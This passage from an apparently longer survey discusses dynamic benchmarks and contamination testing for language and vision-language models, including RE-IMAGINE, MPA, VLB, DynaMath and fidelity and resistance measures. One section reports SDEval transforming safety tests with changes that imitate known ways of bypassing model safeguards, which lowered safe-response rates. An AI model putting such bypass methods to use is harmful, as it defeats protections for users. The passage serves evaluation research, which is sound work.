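|---|---|---|
| SampleValues | 60 rolls, 4 bags of 9 and 3 cafés | 8 |
| UselessInfo | Ana also bakes twice as many bagels as she sells bags of rolls | 4 |
| CounterFactual | Suppose Ana had sold 2 bags instead of 3 | 6 |
| AddDependence | Suppose 4 of the 40 rolls had burned | 3 |
| InsertConditional | Suppose the cafés get nothing if Ana sells more than 20 rolls in bags | 0 |

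A sixth change turns the question into a yes-or-no problem and tests whether the model understands that removing a cause would change the outcome. SampleValues and UselessInfo leave the original reasoning intact. The other changes add a final statement that revises something the model has already read, and Xu and colleagues class them as testing a higher level of reasoning.

For SampleValues, software swaps the numbers in the text. For the other changes, GPT-4o writes the new sentence and then translates the whole question back into Python, and the result has to match the computed answer. The new values and final answer must keep the type and sign of the originals. These general rules take less work than writing conditions for each story, but they miss some impossible cases. For example, if a child has 10 apples, gives away 12 and then buys 5, the answer of 3 passes even though the child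 didn't have 12 apples to give away.

A solution program can also reach the right answer through the wrong calculation. Suppose a story calls for 2 × 2 and the program computes 2 + 2. Both give 4, so the item passes the initial check. If RE-IMAGINE then changes the numbers to 3 and 5, the gold answer becomes 8 when it should be 15. DARG is less prone to this error because it writes a new story from the graph. The new story would be about addition and 8 would be correct, although the item would no longer test the same thing as its seed.

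Most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested scored around 95% on the original GSM8K questions. Changing the numbers lowered nearly all of these scores by about 10%, and adding the revising statements lowered them further. The extra steps alone do not explain the larger drops, because models did worse on three-step questions with a revising statement than on original seven-step questions. Most models improved considerably when the prompt included solved examples of both original and changed questions, so some of the difficulty probably came from the unfamiliar format.

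RE-IMAGINE also works on benchmarks that consist of code. For CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about code, it changes a short Python function and runs it to find the new output. For a test about loops in C programs, it adds irrelevant variables, so every correct answer to the original question remains correct. Calculated gold answers are most reliable in such cases because no language model has to translate a story into a program or back.

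### Rewriting by language models

Most questions about history, law or biology cannot be turned into a program. Meta Probing Agents (MPA), also called DyVal 2, was an early attempt to transform such questions automatically. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo in two roles. The *probing agent* rewrote a question, and the *judge* compared the new version with the original and answered yes or no. If the answer was no, the probing agent tried again.

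Suppose a seed item asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis and offers oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. MPA can make five changes:

- It paraphrases the question, for example by asking which gas a plant absorbs from the air to make sugar.
- It paraphrases the options where that is possible without changing their meaning.
- It adds context that does not help, such as a sentence about the pores in a leaf.
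- It adds a wrong option, such as argon.
- It shuffles the options. Ordinary code does this, with no need for a judge.

The gold answer is still carbon dioxide, whatever letter it now has. It is not recalculated, so whether it is still the only right answer depends on the rewriting and the judge. If the new option were "carbonic acid gas", an old name for carbon dioxide, the item would have two right answers. The judge could also miss a changed answer, because its instructions for a paraphrased question are to check whether both versions test the same concept or area of knowledge. A question about the gas that plants give off could pass that check even though its answer is oxygen.

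All six models in the 2024 experiments scored lower on the rewritten versions of all four benchmarks. GPT-4-Turbo's results were:

| Benchmark | Original | Rewritten | Changes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.4% | 68.9% | All five |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.2% | 84.7% | All five |
| GSM8K | 95.2% | 88.5% | Paraphrase and context |
| Three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard | 88.5% | 87.8% | Paraphrase and context |

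Zhu and colleagues took the drops as a sign of contamination and suggested that models had memorised knowledge benchmarks especially, because scores fell most on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. But those two benchmarks also received more changes. A fifth option lowers the success rate of random guessing from 25% to 20%, and a plausible wrong option can mislead a model that has never seen the question. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, adding an option was among the changes that lowered scores most, while shuffling the options had little effect.

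The researchers tried the same method on 30 reasoning questions newly written by experts. GPT-4 scored 60% on both the original and rewritten versions, which suggests that rewriting does not make every question harder. This is a useful control for the GSM8K result, but it provides little evidence about the drop of over 15 points on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge.

MPA depended on GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model of its day. When GPT-3.5-Turbo or Gemini Pro rewrote the questions, they often changed the meaning, and GPT-4-Turbo did not reliably detect the changes. When the weaker models were used as judges, they accepted too many faulty questions. GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the models tested, so it answered questions that it had written and approved itself.

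*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses rewritten questions to open a longer conversation. GPT-4o modified benchmark questions, put the same modified versions to every model, and gave feedback on wrong answers without revealing the solution. When GPT-4o was itself interviewed on problems from MATH, it scored 55.3% in the ordinary setting, 44.4% on its first attempt at the modified questions, and 63.6% after two rounds of feedback. The initial drop is not purely an effect of the rewriting, because the interviewer also marked down errors in the working. The interviewing also added errors, because even GPT-4o, the most accurate interviewer tested, was only about 90% accurate.

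### New questions at other cognitive levels

Some systems keep a question's topic but change the kind of thinking needed to answer it. They usually follow *Bloom's taxonomy*, a scheme from education that runs from remembering a fact through applying and analysing it to evaluating and creating. For example, a question about the boiling point of water at sea level, which tests memory, might become one about why pasta takes longer to cook on a mountain. The new question requires an explanation, so the old answer no longer applies.

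*Automating Dataset Updates Towards Reliable and Timely Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which the language model that writes the question also writes the reference answer. Given the basketball player Jamal Murray as a topic, the model might ask when he was drafted into the NBA, by which team and from which college. The model is instructed to return nothing if it cannot answer its own question. Users can control the overall difficulty by requesting more questions at one level than at another. The reference answers depend on what the question-writing model knows, so a better-informed model can lose points for a correct answer.

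More recent systems base the answer on a source. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) starts from professional guidelines on diet and teaching. Each question describes a situation and asks which recommended practice it violates. A model turns each multiple-choice question into four versions by rewriting the options. The simplest version repeats the guideline's wording, and the others require more thought. This produced 20,000 questions per subject from 5,000 situations. The correct option can be traced to the guideline, but the rewritten options still have to preserve its meaning.

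Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generate questions from textbook chapters instead of old test items. Gemini 3.1 Pro first builds a solution in which every step applies an idea from the chapter, then writes a question that the solution answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps against the chapter, which is easier than solving the question unaided, and sends faulty items back for repair. In early trials, easy and medium questions barely distinguished between the models, so the final benchmarks contain only hard ones. Human checking remained slow, and experts spent about 24 minutes on each problem in the samples they reviewed.

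### Choosing between the techniques

| Technique | Source of the gold answer | Subjects | Main cost | Control of difficulty | Distinct variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Formula | Mostly problems with numbers | Writing and checking each template | Ranges of numbers | Often thousands per template |
| Generated problems (DyVal, BeyondBench) | Program or solver | Maths, logic, puzzles | Writing a generator for each task | Size settings | Hundreds to trillions or more |
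| Altered structures (DARG, RE-IMAGINE) | Program extracted from the seed item | Mostly reasoning and code | Model calls and checks of the extraction | Number and type of changes | Many, limited by the seed items |
| Model rewriting (MPA) | Seed item, with a judge's approval | Almost any | A strong model and human checks | Choice of changes, with uncertain effects | No fixed limit, but many are similar |
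| New questions at other levels | Writing model or source text | Almost any | Expert review | Requested level | No fixed limit |

Templates can cover subjects beyond school arithmetic. Mondorf and colleagues also used existing collections for finance and for chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. But templates only work when someone can write the solution as a procedure. Chen and colleagues make the same division in their survey, listing DyVal and DARG under reasoning and MPA under knowledge.

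The size settings of generators give the finest control, but larger problems are not always harder. In DARG's bracket-matching task, GPT-4 became more accurate when the input grew slightly and less accurate only when it grew a lot. In BeyondBench, models often did better on puzzles that replace letters with digits when the words were longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues. Difficulty can also differ between people and models. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the average of 82 university-educated people on most of DyVal's hardest maths and logic tasks. Testing the settings on several models is therefore a better way to get rounds of equal difficulty than relying on graph size.

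For numerical problems and code, calculating the answers works better, and a language model can still vary the wording afterwards if someone checks that the facts are unchanged. Factual questions can only be rewritten or replaced with new ones, and rewriting can do less against contamination there. A model that learned from a leaked test item that plants take in carbon dioxide can answer a paraphrase just as well as a model that learned it from a textbook.

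## Transforming images and questions together: Vision-Language Bootstrapping

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. A typical benchmark item pairs a picture with a question, so researchers can make a variant by changing either half. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Vision-Language Bootstrapping (VLB), which edits the picture and rewrites the question but keeps the gold answer. Like Meta Probing Agents, VLB depends on a judge, because no program can calculate whether the gold answer still fits an edited photograph.

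### Overlap with training data

Yang and colleagues first measured how much three image benchmarks overlap with public training data. SEEDBench and MMBench use multiple-choice questions, and MME uses yes-or-no questions. The training sets were COCO-Caption, CC3M and 100 million images from LAION, all of which contain captioned images.

To measure contamination, the team first compared each benchmark image with the training images using CLIPScore, a similarity score from a model that represents pictures as lists of numbers. A score above 0.9 counted as a match. For each matched image, the team then used GPT-4 to check whether the training caption gave away the answer to the benchmark question. For example, if the question was about a kitchen floor and the caption mentioned tiles, both the image and the question counted as contaminated. The rates varied with the benchmark and the training set,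 with highs of 84.46% for images alone and 33.13% for images with their questions.

Neither step shows that a model memorised anything. Photographs of two similar kitchens could score above 0.9, and a heavily cropped copy could score below it. A caption that mentions tiles is not a copy of the test question. Yang and colleagues also did not check whether the models they tested had trained on these three sets. They point out that real training sets are far larger than 100 million images, so the true overlap could be higher. Their method also misses questions that leaked without their images. They cite a likely case from earlier research: Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on the benchmark MMMU without the images, 17.9 percentage points more than the language model it was built on.

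### The seven changes

VLB has three ways to change an image and four ways to change a question. Yang and colleagues labelled each one "easy" or "hard" in advance, according to its expected effect.

| Change | How VLB makes it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| V1: add an object | GPT-4V suggests objects and positions, and PowerPaint draws one | Harder |
| V2: remove an object | SAM outlines the objects, GPT-4V picks one by number, and PowerPaint erases it | Easier |
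| V3: extend the image | PowerPaint continues the scene beyond its edges, to 1.5 times the size | Harder |
| L1: substitute words | A language model swaps in synonyms | Harder |
| L2: rephrase | A language model rewrites the question in the role of a particular user | Harder |
| L3: add helpful context | GPT-4V describes the image | Easier |
| L4: add irrelevant context | GPT-4V writes up to 100 words about something else | Harder |

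GPT-4V was OpenAI's model for images and text, PowerPaint is an image editor, and SAM is a model that finds the outlines of objects. V2 needs SAM because GPT-4V was poor at locating objects precisely. But V1 relies on GPT-4V for the exact coordinates of the new object, which may be why some additions cover something important.

In one SEEDBench item, the question is what type of flooring a kitchen has. For V1, GPT-4V receives the image, its size, the question and the correct answer, and suggests ten objects that could be added without changing the answer, each with coordinates for a bounding box. In the published example, PowerPaint adds a plant inside its box. For L4, GPT-4V writes a paragraph about a cookbook on the cupboard and a baking challenge involving pies, which is placed before the unchanged question. When both changes are applied, the model has to identify the flooring from the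 image with the added plant after reading the unrelated paragraph. The other text changes to this item are milder. L1 replaces "kitchen" with "cookroom", and L3 describes the window and countertops but not the floor.

The judge is InternVL-2, a vision-language model with downloadable weights. For V1, it compares the old and new images and decides whether the added object affects the answer. For L4, it decides whether the longer text still poses the same question. If it rejects a variant, VLB generates another, reverting to the original item after five failed attempts. In one faulty V1 variant of a question comparing the sizes of animals, the added laptop covered most of a cat. Human reviewers approved about 96% of the accepted variants, but some of the published examples look doubtful. L3 is supposed to add text that helps without answering the question, but for an MMBench question about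 the type of environment in a picture, the added text ends by describing it as an indoor living space. To illustrate L2, Yang and colleagues turn "How does photosynthesis work?" into a researcher's question about the differences between two kinds of reaction, which needs a different answer.

### Results for single and combined changes

Yang and colleagues first tested nine models on MME, 30% of MMBench and 10% of SEEDBench, and averaged the results over five variants of each change. GPT-4o had the following accuracy, in per cent:

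| Version | SEEDBench | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6 | 87.4 | 77.6 |
| V1, added object | 70.9 | 82.3 | 71.0 |
| V2, removed object | 78.1 | 89.1 | 78.5 |
| V3, extended image | 73.7 | 85.3 | 72.3 |
| L1, new words | 77.0 | 86.6 | 76.2 |
| L2, rephrased | 75.9 | 85.8 | 71.0 |
| L3, helpful context | 78.3 | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| L4, irrelevant context | 74.7 | 81.1 | 73.4 |

V1 lowered every model's score on every benchmark, by between 3 and 9 points. V2 usually raised scores a little. L1 and L2 mostly lowered scores by less than 4 points, whereas L4 lowered them by between 4 and 20 points on MME. But L1 also caused the largest drop, from 74% to 39% for Qwen-VL-Chat on MME. Guessing would get about half of MME's yes-or-no questions right, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

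Some of the published numbers should be read with caution. Qwen-VL-Chat and Monkey-Chat have identical SEEDBench results for all the image changes, which looks like a copying error. For the image changes, the standard deviations across the five variants are mostly below one percentage point, so the drops under V1 are clearly more than noise. For the text changes on MMBench, the standard deviations are as low as 0.0015. They cannot be in percentage points, because one changed answer among roughly 900 questions moves the score by about 0.1 points. If the figures for text changes are fractions, the standard deviations on SEEDBench and MME are 2 to 7 percentage points, about as large as most of the drops under L1 and L2.

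One image change and one text change can be combined in twelve ways. V1 with L4 was the hardest pair and V2 with L3 the easiest. Yang and colleagues ran these two pairs on all of MMBench and on two benchmarks with free-form answers, MM-Vet and LLaVABench. The results for four of the eight models on MMBench and MM-Vet were:

| Model | MMBench: original | V1 + L4 | V2 + L3 | MM-Vet: original | V1 + L4 | V2 + L3 |
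|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.27 | 79.55 | 86.32 | 73.94 | 43.66 | 77.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.36 | 69.04 | 85.17 | 70.77 | 26.10 | 75.91 |
| InternVL-2 | 86.78 | 78.00 | 88.17 | 54.49 | 36.33 | 68.15 |
| Yi-VL-34B | 77.91 | 71.40 | 85.30 | 30.55 | 22.15 | 60.22 |

GPT-4o lost about 6 points on MMBench under the hardest pair but 30 on MM-Vet. The answer options in MMBench may keep a model on topic, while a model that writes freely can start discussing the irrelevant paragraph. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell in the ranking, from fourth of the eight models on the original MMBench to last under V1 with L4.

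The easiest pair of image and question transformations nearly doubled Yi-VL-34B's score on MM-Vet. GPT-4V wrote the helpful descriptions, so a weaker model could use details that GPT-4V had identified in the image. The higher score is therefore a poor measure of Yi-VL-34B's own ability to interpret images.

VLB can also combine several changes of the same kind. Yang and colleagues tested three models as they added an object, then extended the image, then added irrelevant text. Accuracy on SEEDBench and MM-Vet fell with each step, a result they published only as a graph. Accuracy also fell at an increasing rate as they extended the image further, up to twice its size.

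All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The nearest results for newer ones come from Wang, Tian and colleagues, in *SDEval*, a dynamic benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They changed both text and images in MMBench and MM-Vet, with these losses in percentage points:

| Model | MMBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| o3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.2 | 1.9 |
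| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6 | 1.6 |

These small losses do not show that newer models are more robust, because GPT-4o lost even less here. It had lost 6 and 30 points under VLB's hardest pair, so the changes here must have been milder. The three newer models are from 2025, and their results are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would perform under V1 and L4.

### Whether VLB removes the effect of contamination

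Yang and colleagues suggest that the drops in score under the text changes are consistent with benchmark contamination. However, V1, V3 and L4 make items harder as well as new. A model that never saw the original kitchen image could still be distracted by an added plant or a paragraph about pies. V2 and L3 also create new items, yet scores mostly rose. This does not rule out memorisation, because V2 changes the image so little that a model might still recognise it. Yang and colleagues could have separated difficulty from memorisation with newly made seed items and a copy of each model trained on the originals, but they used neither control.

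L1 and L2 add no distractions, so they come closer to isolating the effect of novelty, but a model can be sensitive to wording for reasons unrelated to leaked items. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a single prompt template, using a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in a required format. Its score then fell by up to 6.7 points when the template changed. Without this training, the score of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B changed by at most 0.7 points on any of seven benchmarks.

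The choice of image editor also affects the results. When Yang and colleagues replaced PowerPaint with BrushNet, the losses of three models under V1 fell from 4.5–6.3 points to 2.7–5.4 points. The loss for one of them, TransCore-M, shrank by about 40%. The rest of the procedure was the same, so part of the effect of "adding an object" comes from how the editor paints it.

The fallback rule adds a smaller distortion because it leaves some original items in the transformed set. Yang and colleagues do not report how many, but the judge's rejections set an upper limit. The highest average was 0.44 rejections per item, for V1 on MMBench. An original returns only after five rejections, so at most 0.44 / 5, or about 9%, of the items can have been originals. At that limit, a true loss of 5.5 points would appear as 5.0. The returned originals are also not a random sample, since they come from images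 that are hard to edit safely. *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of exam questions with a GPT-based judge, deletes the failures instead. This keeps the originals out but also removes the images that are hard to edit from the test.

InternVL-2 is both the judge and one of the tested models, so it might gain an advantage by favouring variants it can interpret. The results show no obvious sign of this, as InternVL-2 had the largest loss of the nine models under V1 on MMBench. But if it misses the same visual details when judging and when answering, it can approve a faulty item that then counts against a model with better visual perception.

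The most direct evidence for VLB's claim to reduce contamination is a second overlap measurement. Yang and colleagues applied their two steps to the V1 and L4 variants and found much less overlap with the training sets. For images, the similarity threshold of 0.9 makes this result almost automatic. On MMBench, images edited with V1 had an average similarity of 0.82 to their originals, so painting in a large object is often enough to bring a picture below the threshold, even though a model may still recognise the rest of the scene.

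The evidence on text is even less convincing. Among the SEEDBench items whose images matched LAION, GPT-4 judged that the captions answered 65% of the original questions but only 40% after L4. But L4 leaves the question unchanged, so a caption that mentions the tiled floor still answers it after L4 adds a paragraph about pies. The added text probably confused GPT-4. Even by this measure, 19% to 71% of the questions remained contaminated after L4, depending on the benchmark and training set.

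Image edits are also useless against contamination if a model can answer the question without the image. *DatBench* (DatologyAI, 2026) found that models could do this for up to 70% of the questions in some evaluations. If a model can answer such a question from leaked data or general knowledge, it can still do so after V1, V2 or V3 edits the image.

### Changing the answer along with the image

VLB always keeps the gold answer, so a model that memorised "tiles" and still recognises the kitchen gets the variant right. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, therefore think the answer has to change. Their method picks another of the answer options at random. In one item, which asks about the speed limit on a road, it changes the answer from 35 to 45. GPT-4o then writes a detailed description of the scene with the new sign,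 and an image generator redraws the photograph from that description and the outlines of the original.

Park and colleagues tried this on models they had trained on the test items. Before this training, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 38% on the original items from the benchmark MMStar and 69% on the edited ones, so the edits made the items much easier. After one round of training on the originals, it scored 53% on them and 44% on the edited versions. This drop is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a drop under V1, because harder items cannot explain it. The method loses many items, though. After people removed the images that did not clearly show the new answer, about a third of MMStar's 1,500 items and 440 of the 765 in another benchmark, RealWorldQA, remained.

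Another approach keeps the image and changes the question. Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2025), in *KBE-DME*, object that VLB sometimes leaves the core of a question unchanged and gives little control over difficulty. In their method, GPT-4o lists facts about the image as links between two things, marks the links needed for the answer, and adds more from general knowledge. If the seed question is "Which animal is in the picture?" and the answer is a panda, the next question might be "Which country does this animal come from?", followed by "What is the capital of that country?" Each added link changes the answer and makes the question harder.

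Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the benchmark OK-VQA fell from 49.9% to 32.9% with three added links. Of five models, LLaVA-OneVision scored highest on the original questions and lowest with one added link. It may have been trained on similar questions, or it may have learned fewer facts than the other models. GPT-4o scored highest on the new questions, but it had also written them and judged the answers.

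### Images from programs and image generators

A program can draw a diagram and calculate the answer from the same numbers, so no judge is needed. For *DynaMath*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote 501 Python programs, each based on one seed maths question. A program picks random conditions, draws the matching graph, chart or figure, and calculates the correct answer. The variants can differ in numbers, shapes, colours, function types or network layouts. In 31 of the programs, the image is fixed and only the text changes. The team left out questions whose images were too complicated to program, so DynaMath covers diagrams and provides little evidence about photographs.

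Zou and colleagues generated ten variants per seed question. They recorded the average accuracy and the share of seed questions that a model answered correctly in all ten variants, which they call worst-case accuracy:

| Model | Average accuracy | All ten variants correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% |

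Twenty science and engineering students averaged 77.3% on two variants per question. Their worst-case accuracy over ten variants is unknown and could also be low, since someone with an independent 77.3% chance of getting each variant right would get all ten right only about 8% of the time. The gap between the two columns is therefore not enough to show a specific weakness.

Repeated runs give better evidence. When GPT-4o answered the same questions five times, its later answers matched the first 94% of the time. On about 22% of the seed questions, it consistently solved some variants and consistently failed others. One of these questions is whether the function |*x* − *a*|, whose graph is a V with its corner at *x* = *a*, is differentiable at *x* = 0. It is, unless *a* = 0. In seven of eight further variants with a shifted corner, GPT-4o placed the corner at zero and got the answer wrong.

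That failure could come from memorising a textbook example, but Zou and colleagues found few clear cases of memorisation. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept answering 2π to a question about the period of a wave, even when the graph showed a different period. Such cases made up 4.1% of the questions it got wrong. In a separate breakdown of its errors, 33% were misread figures, 27% faulty reasoning and 19% miscalculations. The researchers attribute many of the miscalculations to random numbers that are less convenient than those in ordinary exercises, so some variants are harder than their seed questions.

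They also report that the models did worse on more advanced questions, but the published averages are inconsistent. GPT-4o's published average on university-level questions is 36.8%, but it would have to be about 65% to produce the overall 63.7%, given its scores on the other two levels and the number of questions at each level. Claude's published average at university level is lower than its worst-case accuracy, which is impossible.

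An image generator can cover more varied scenes than a plotting program, but it may not draw what the prompt describes. *Dysca* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a subject, an attribute, a background and one of 51 styles into a prompt, such as one for a white kettle on a lawn in the style of a phone photograph. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws the picture, and fixed rules turn the prompt into questions. One question might ask which object is in the picture, with "kettle" as the gold answer. The released version has 617,000 questions on 20 kinds of perception task, including recognising animals, landmarks, clothes and printed text.

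The gold answers are right only if each image shows what its prompt describes. To check this, the developers used CLIP to compare images with prompts, and a text-recognition program for images containing writing. They also removed questions that the six best models got wrong or said had no correct option. Together, these steps removed about 40% of the samples. The developers observed that nearly all the items caught by the models were faulty. However, this last filter can still remove valid questions that are too hard for current models, and the benchmark needs such questions to prevent saturation. It also favours the six models over those not used in the selection.

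Dysca does well on a different check, which is whether its questions require the images. All 26 tested models scored between 32% and 36% without the images, close to random guessing, whereas GPT-4o scored 75.7% with them and GLM-4V, the best model, scored 82.1%. When the developers printed a wrong answer on the image, GPT-4o dropped to 56.3% and GLM-4V to 52.1%. Noise and similar damage to the images changed most scores by only about a point.

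It is less certain that results on generated images carry over to real ones. The developers compared Dysca's ranking of models with rankings from benchmarks of existing images. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.70 with MMBench, 0.90 with OCRBench and 0.46 with SeedBench-2. Restricting Dysca to realistic styles raised the SeedBench-2 correlation to 0.64. The developers see this as support for synthetic images, but the MMBench and OCRBench values match what only five models would give if one or two pairs were in a different order. With five models, unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time.

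### Changing safety tests

Safety benchmarks often test whether a model refuses a harmful request or responds with a suitable warning, so a transformation may have no single correct answer to preserve. SDEval transforms these benchmarks by changing the text, changing the image, and moving content between the two. Some of these changes imitate known ways to bypass a model's safeguards. GPT-4o checks that the generated images keep the essential content, and a scoring model judges whether the responses are safe.

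Wang and colleagues tried fifteen changes and used the two most effective for their main tests. On MLLMGuard, a benchmark in English and Chinese, the share of fully safe responses fell as follows:

| Model | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| o3 | 43.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 24.7% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 39.0% | 21.4% |

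Wang and colleagues infer that the models may have memorised safe answers and that leaked test data helped their original scores. This does not follow, because a method designed to defeat safeguards should lower the scores even of a model that never saw the test. Because they chose the two most effective of fifteen changes, the result is also closer to a worst case than to typical use. In their comparison of single changes, an instruction to answer step by step lowered InternVL-Chat-V1.5's share of safe responses from 40% to 31%. That instruction left the request and the image unchanged, so a model that had memorised the test item would still have seen the whole item.

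## Experiments that contaminate models on purpose

Researchers working on text benchmarks have compared a clean model with a copy trained on the test items, which VLB's developers did not do. Some first wanted to know whether a model could benefit from training on reworded test items.

### Training on reworded items

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a strong language model such as GPT-4 to reword the items of three benchmarks. If a new version still shared long runs of words with the original, they generated another, so that the usual overlap checks would miss it. They then trained models on the reworded items and tested them on the originals:

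| Benchmark | Model | Before training | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These scores were similar to GPT-4's. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU items still raised the score on the English originals to 80.9%. The training used 16 passes over the MMLU items, so accidental contamination would probably have a smaller effect. But if memorised content carries over from a paraphrase to the original, it may well carry over the other way too, inflating the dynamic benchmark scores of models that trained on the original questions.

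### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested this for 20 transformations. They first screened 14 models for earlier contamination by checking whether each one gave high probability even to the least predictable words in the test items, gave higher probability to the items in their published order than in a shuffled order, or could predict a hidden wrong answer option. Ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters passed. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (a test of truthfulness) and RepliQA, which has questions about fictional entities. RepliQA needed no screening because it came out in December 2024, too late for the models to have trained on it.

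Some models that passed the screening may already have been contaminated. Qwen2.5-3B failed because it was good at guessing the hidden options in ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but the larger Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B passed. Models from one family often share much of their training data, so the larger two may have seen the same items. If they had, further training on those items would change little, and the unchanged test would look more resistant to contamination than it is.

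The researchers then contaminated each model in two ways. For *mild* contamination, they mixed three copies of the test items with 20,000 general training examples and trained the model on the mixture once. For *intensive* contamination, they trained it three times on the test items alone, so it saw each item as often as in the mild case.

Fidelity and contamination resistance both compare lists of results item by item. Let *R*(*M*, *D*) be the list of results, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, of a clean model *M* on the original benchmark *D*. Let *T*(*D*) be the transformed benchmark and *M*′ the copy of the model that trained on *D*. The *normalised Hamming distance* *H* between two lists is the share of positions in which they differ. Then

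fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *T*(*D*)))

resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *T*(*D*)), *R*(*M*′, *T*(*D*)))

Take a benchmark of five items:

| Item | Clean model, original | Clean model, transformed | Trained model, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clean model's results on the original and transformed versions differ only on item 3, so fidelity is 4/5 = 0.8. On the transformed versions, the clean and trained models differ on items 2, 3 and 4, so resistance is 2/5 = 0.4.

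Some earlier researchers had called a transformation successful if it brought a contaminated model's accuracy back to the clean level. The transformation in this example meets that standard, because the clean model scores 60% on the originals and the trained model scores 60% on the transformed items. But the trained model solves one item that the clean model failed, and fails another that the clean model solved. Sun and colleagues introduced their two measures to detect such cases. Each measure is easy to satisfy alone, since an unchanged benchmark has a fidelity of 1, and replacing a maths test with a history test would give high resistance.

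### Results for the 20 transformations

GPT-4o carried out all the transformations. Sixteen of them preserve the answer, including typos, synonyms, translation, extra context, shuffled options and several combinations. One combination is MPA, the method that pairs a rewriting model with a judge. Another, ITD, adds relevant context, changes the sentence structure, swaps in synonyms and, where there are options, paraphrases them. The averages over the ten models under mild contamination include these:

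| Transformation | MMLU: fidelity | MMLU: resistance | RepliQA: fidelity | RepliQA: resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.969 | 0.757 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| Into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.995 | 0.710 |
| Into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.963 | 0.801 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.871 |

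Contamination altered 11.8% of the results on the unchanged MMLU and 9.9% with MPA, so MPA's six kinds of rewriting together removed only about a sixth of the effect. They also changed the clean models' results on almost a third of the items. Light edits such as typos and synonyms barely changed resistance to contamination.

Translation into Chinese worked much better on RepliQA, where the share of altered results fell from 29.1% to 3.4%. The models had memorised invented facts in English and mostly could not produce them when asked in Chinese. On MMLU, the same translation was no better than leaving the test unchanged. Perhaps models can recognise a memorised answer among four translated options more easily than they can produce one.

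Sun and colleagues tested whether each method's resistance was significantly higher than that of the unchanged benchmark. MPA and ITD passed on some benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and RepliQA, but no answer-preserving method passed on all five. Passing on all five is a strict standard when only ten models are tested. On ARC-Challenge, mild contamination changed only 7.7% of the results on the unchanged test, which left little room for improvement. The evidence that light rewording fails is more convincing, because its gains were tiny as well as inconsistent.

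The remaining four transformations write new questions. One imitates the style of the seed item with a different concept, and the others ask for recall, application or analysis, following the Bloom-based method from *Automating Dataset Updates*. They were tried only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, with these results under mild contamination:

| New questions | ARC-Challenge: fidelity | ARC-Challenge: resistance | MMLU: fidelity | MMLU: resistance |
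|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.763 | 0.951 | 0.696 | 0.912 |
| Recall | 0.766 | 0.979 | 0.655 | 0.971 |
| Application | 0.728 | 0.951 | 0.658 | 0.942 |
| Analysis | 0.763 | 0.976 | 0.666 | 0.970 |

All four were significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged test on both benchmarks. New questions therefore worked better than rewording, but the resulting test no longer measures quite the same thing as the original.

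GSM-Symbolic uses templates to change the numbers in a maths problem while keeping the problem itself. None of the 20 transformations does this, so the poor results for rewording do not apply to templates.

### Problems with the two measures

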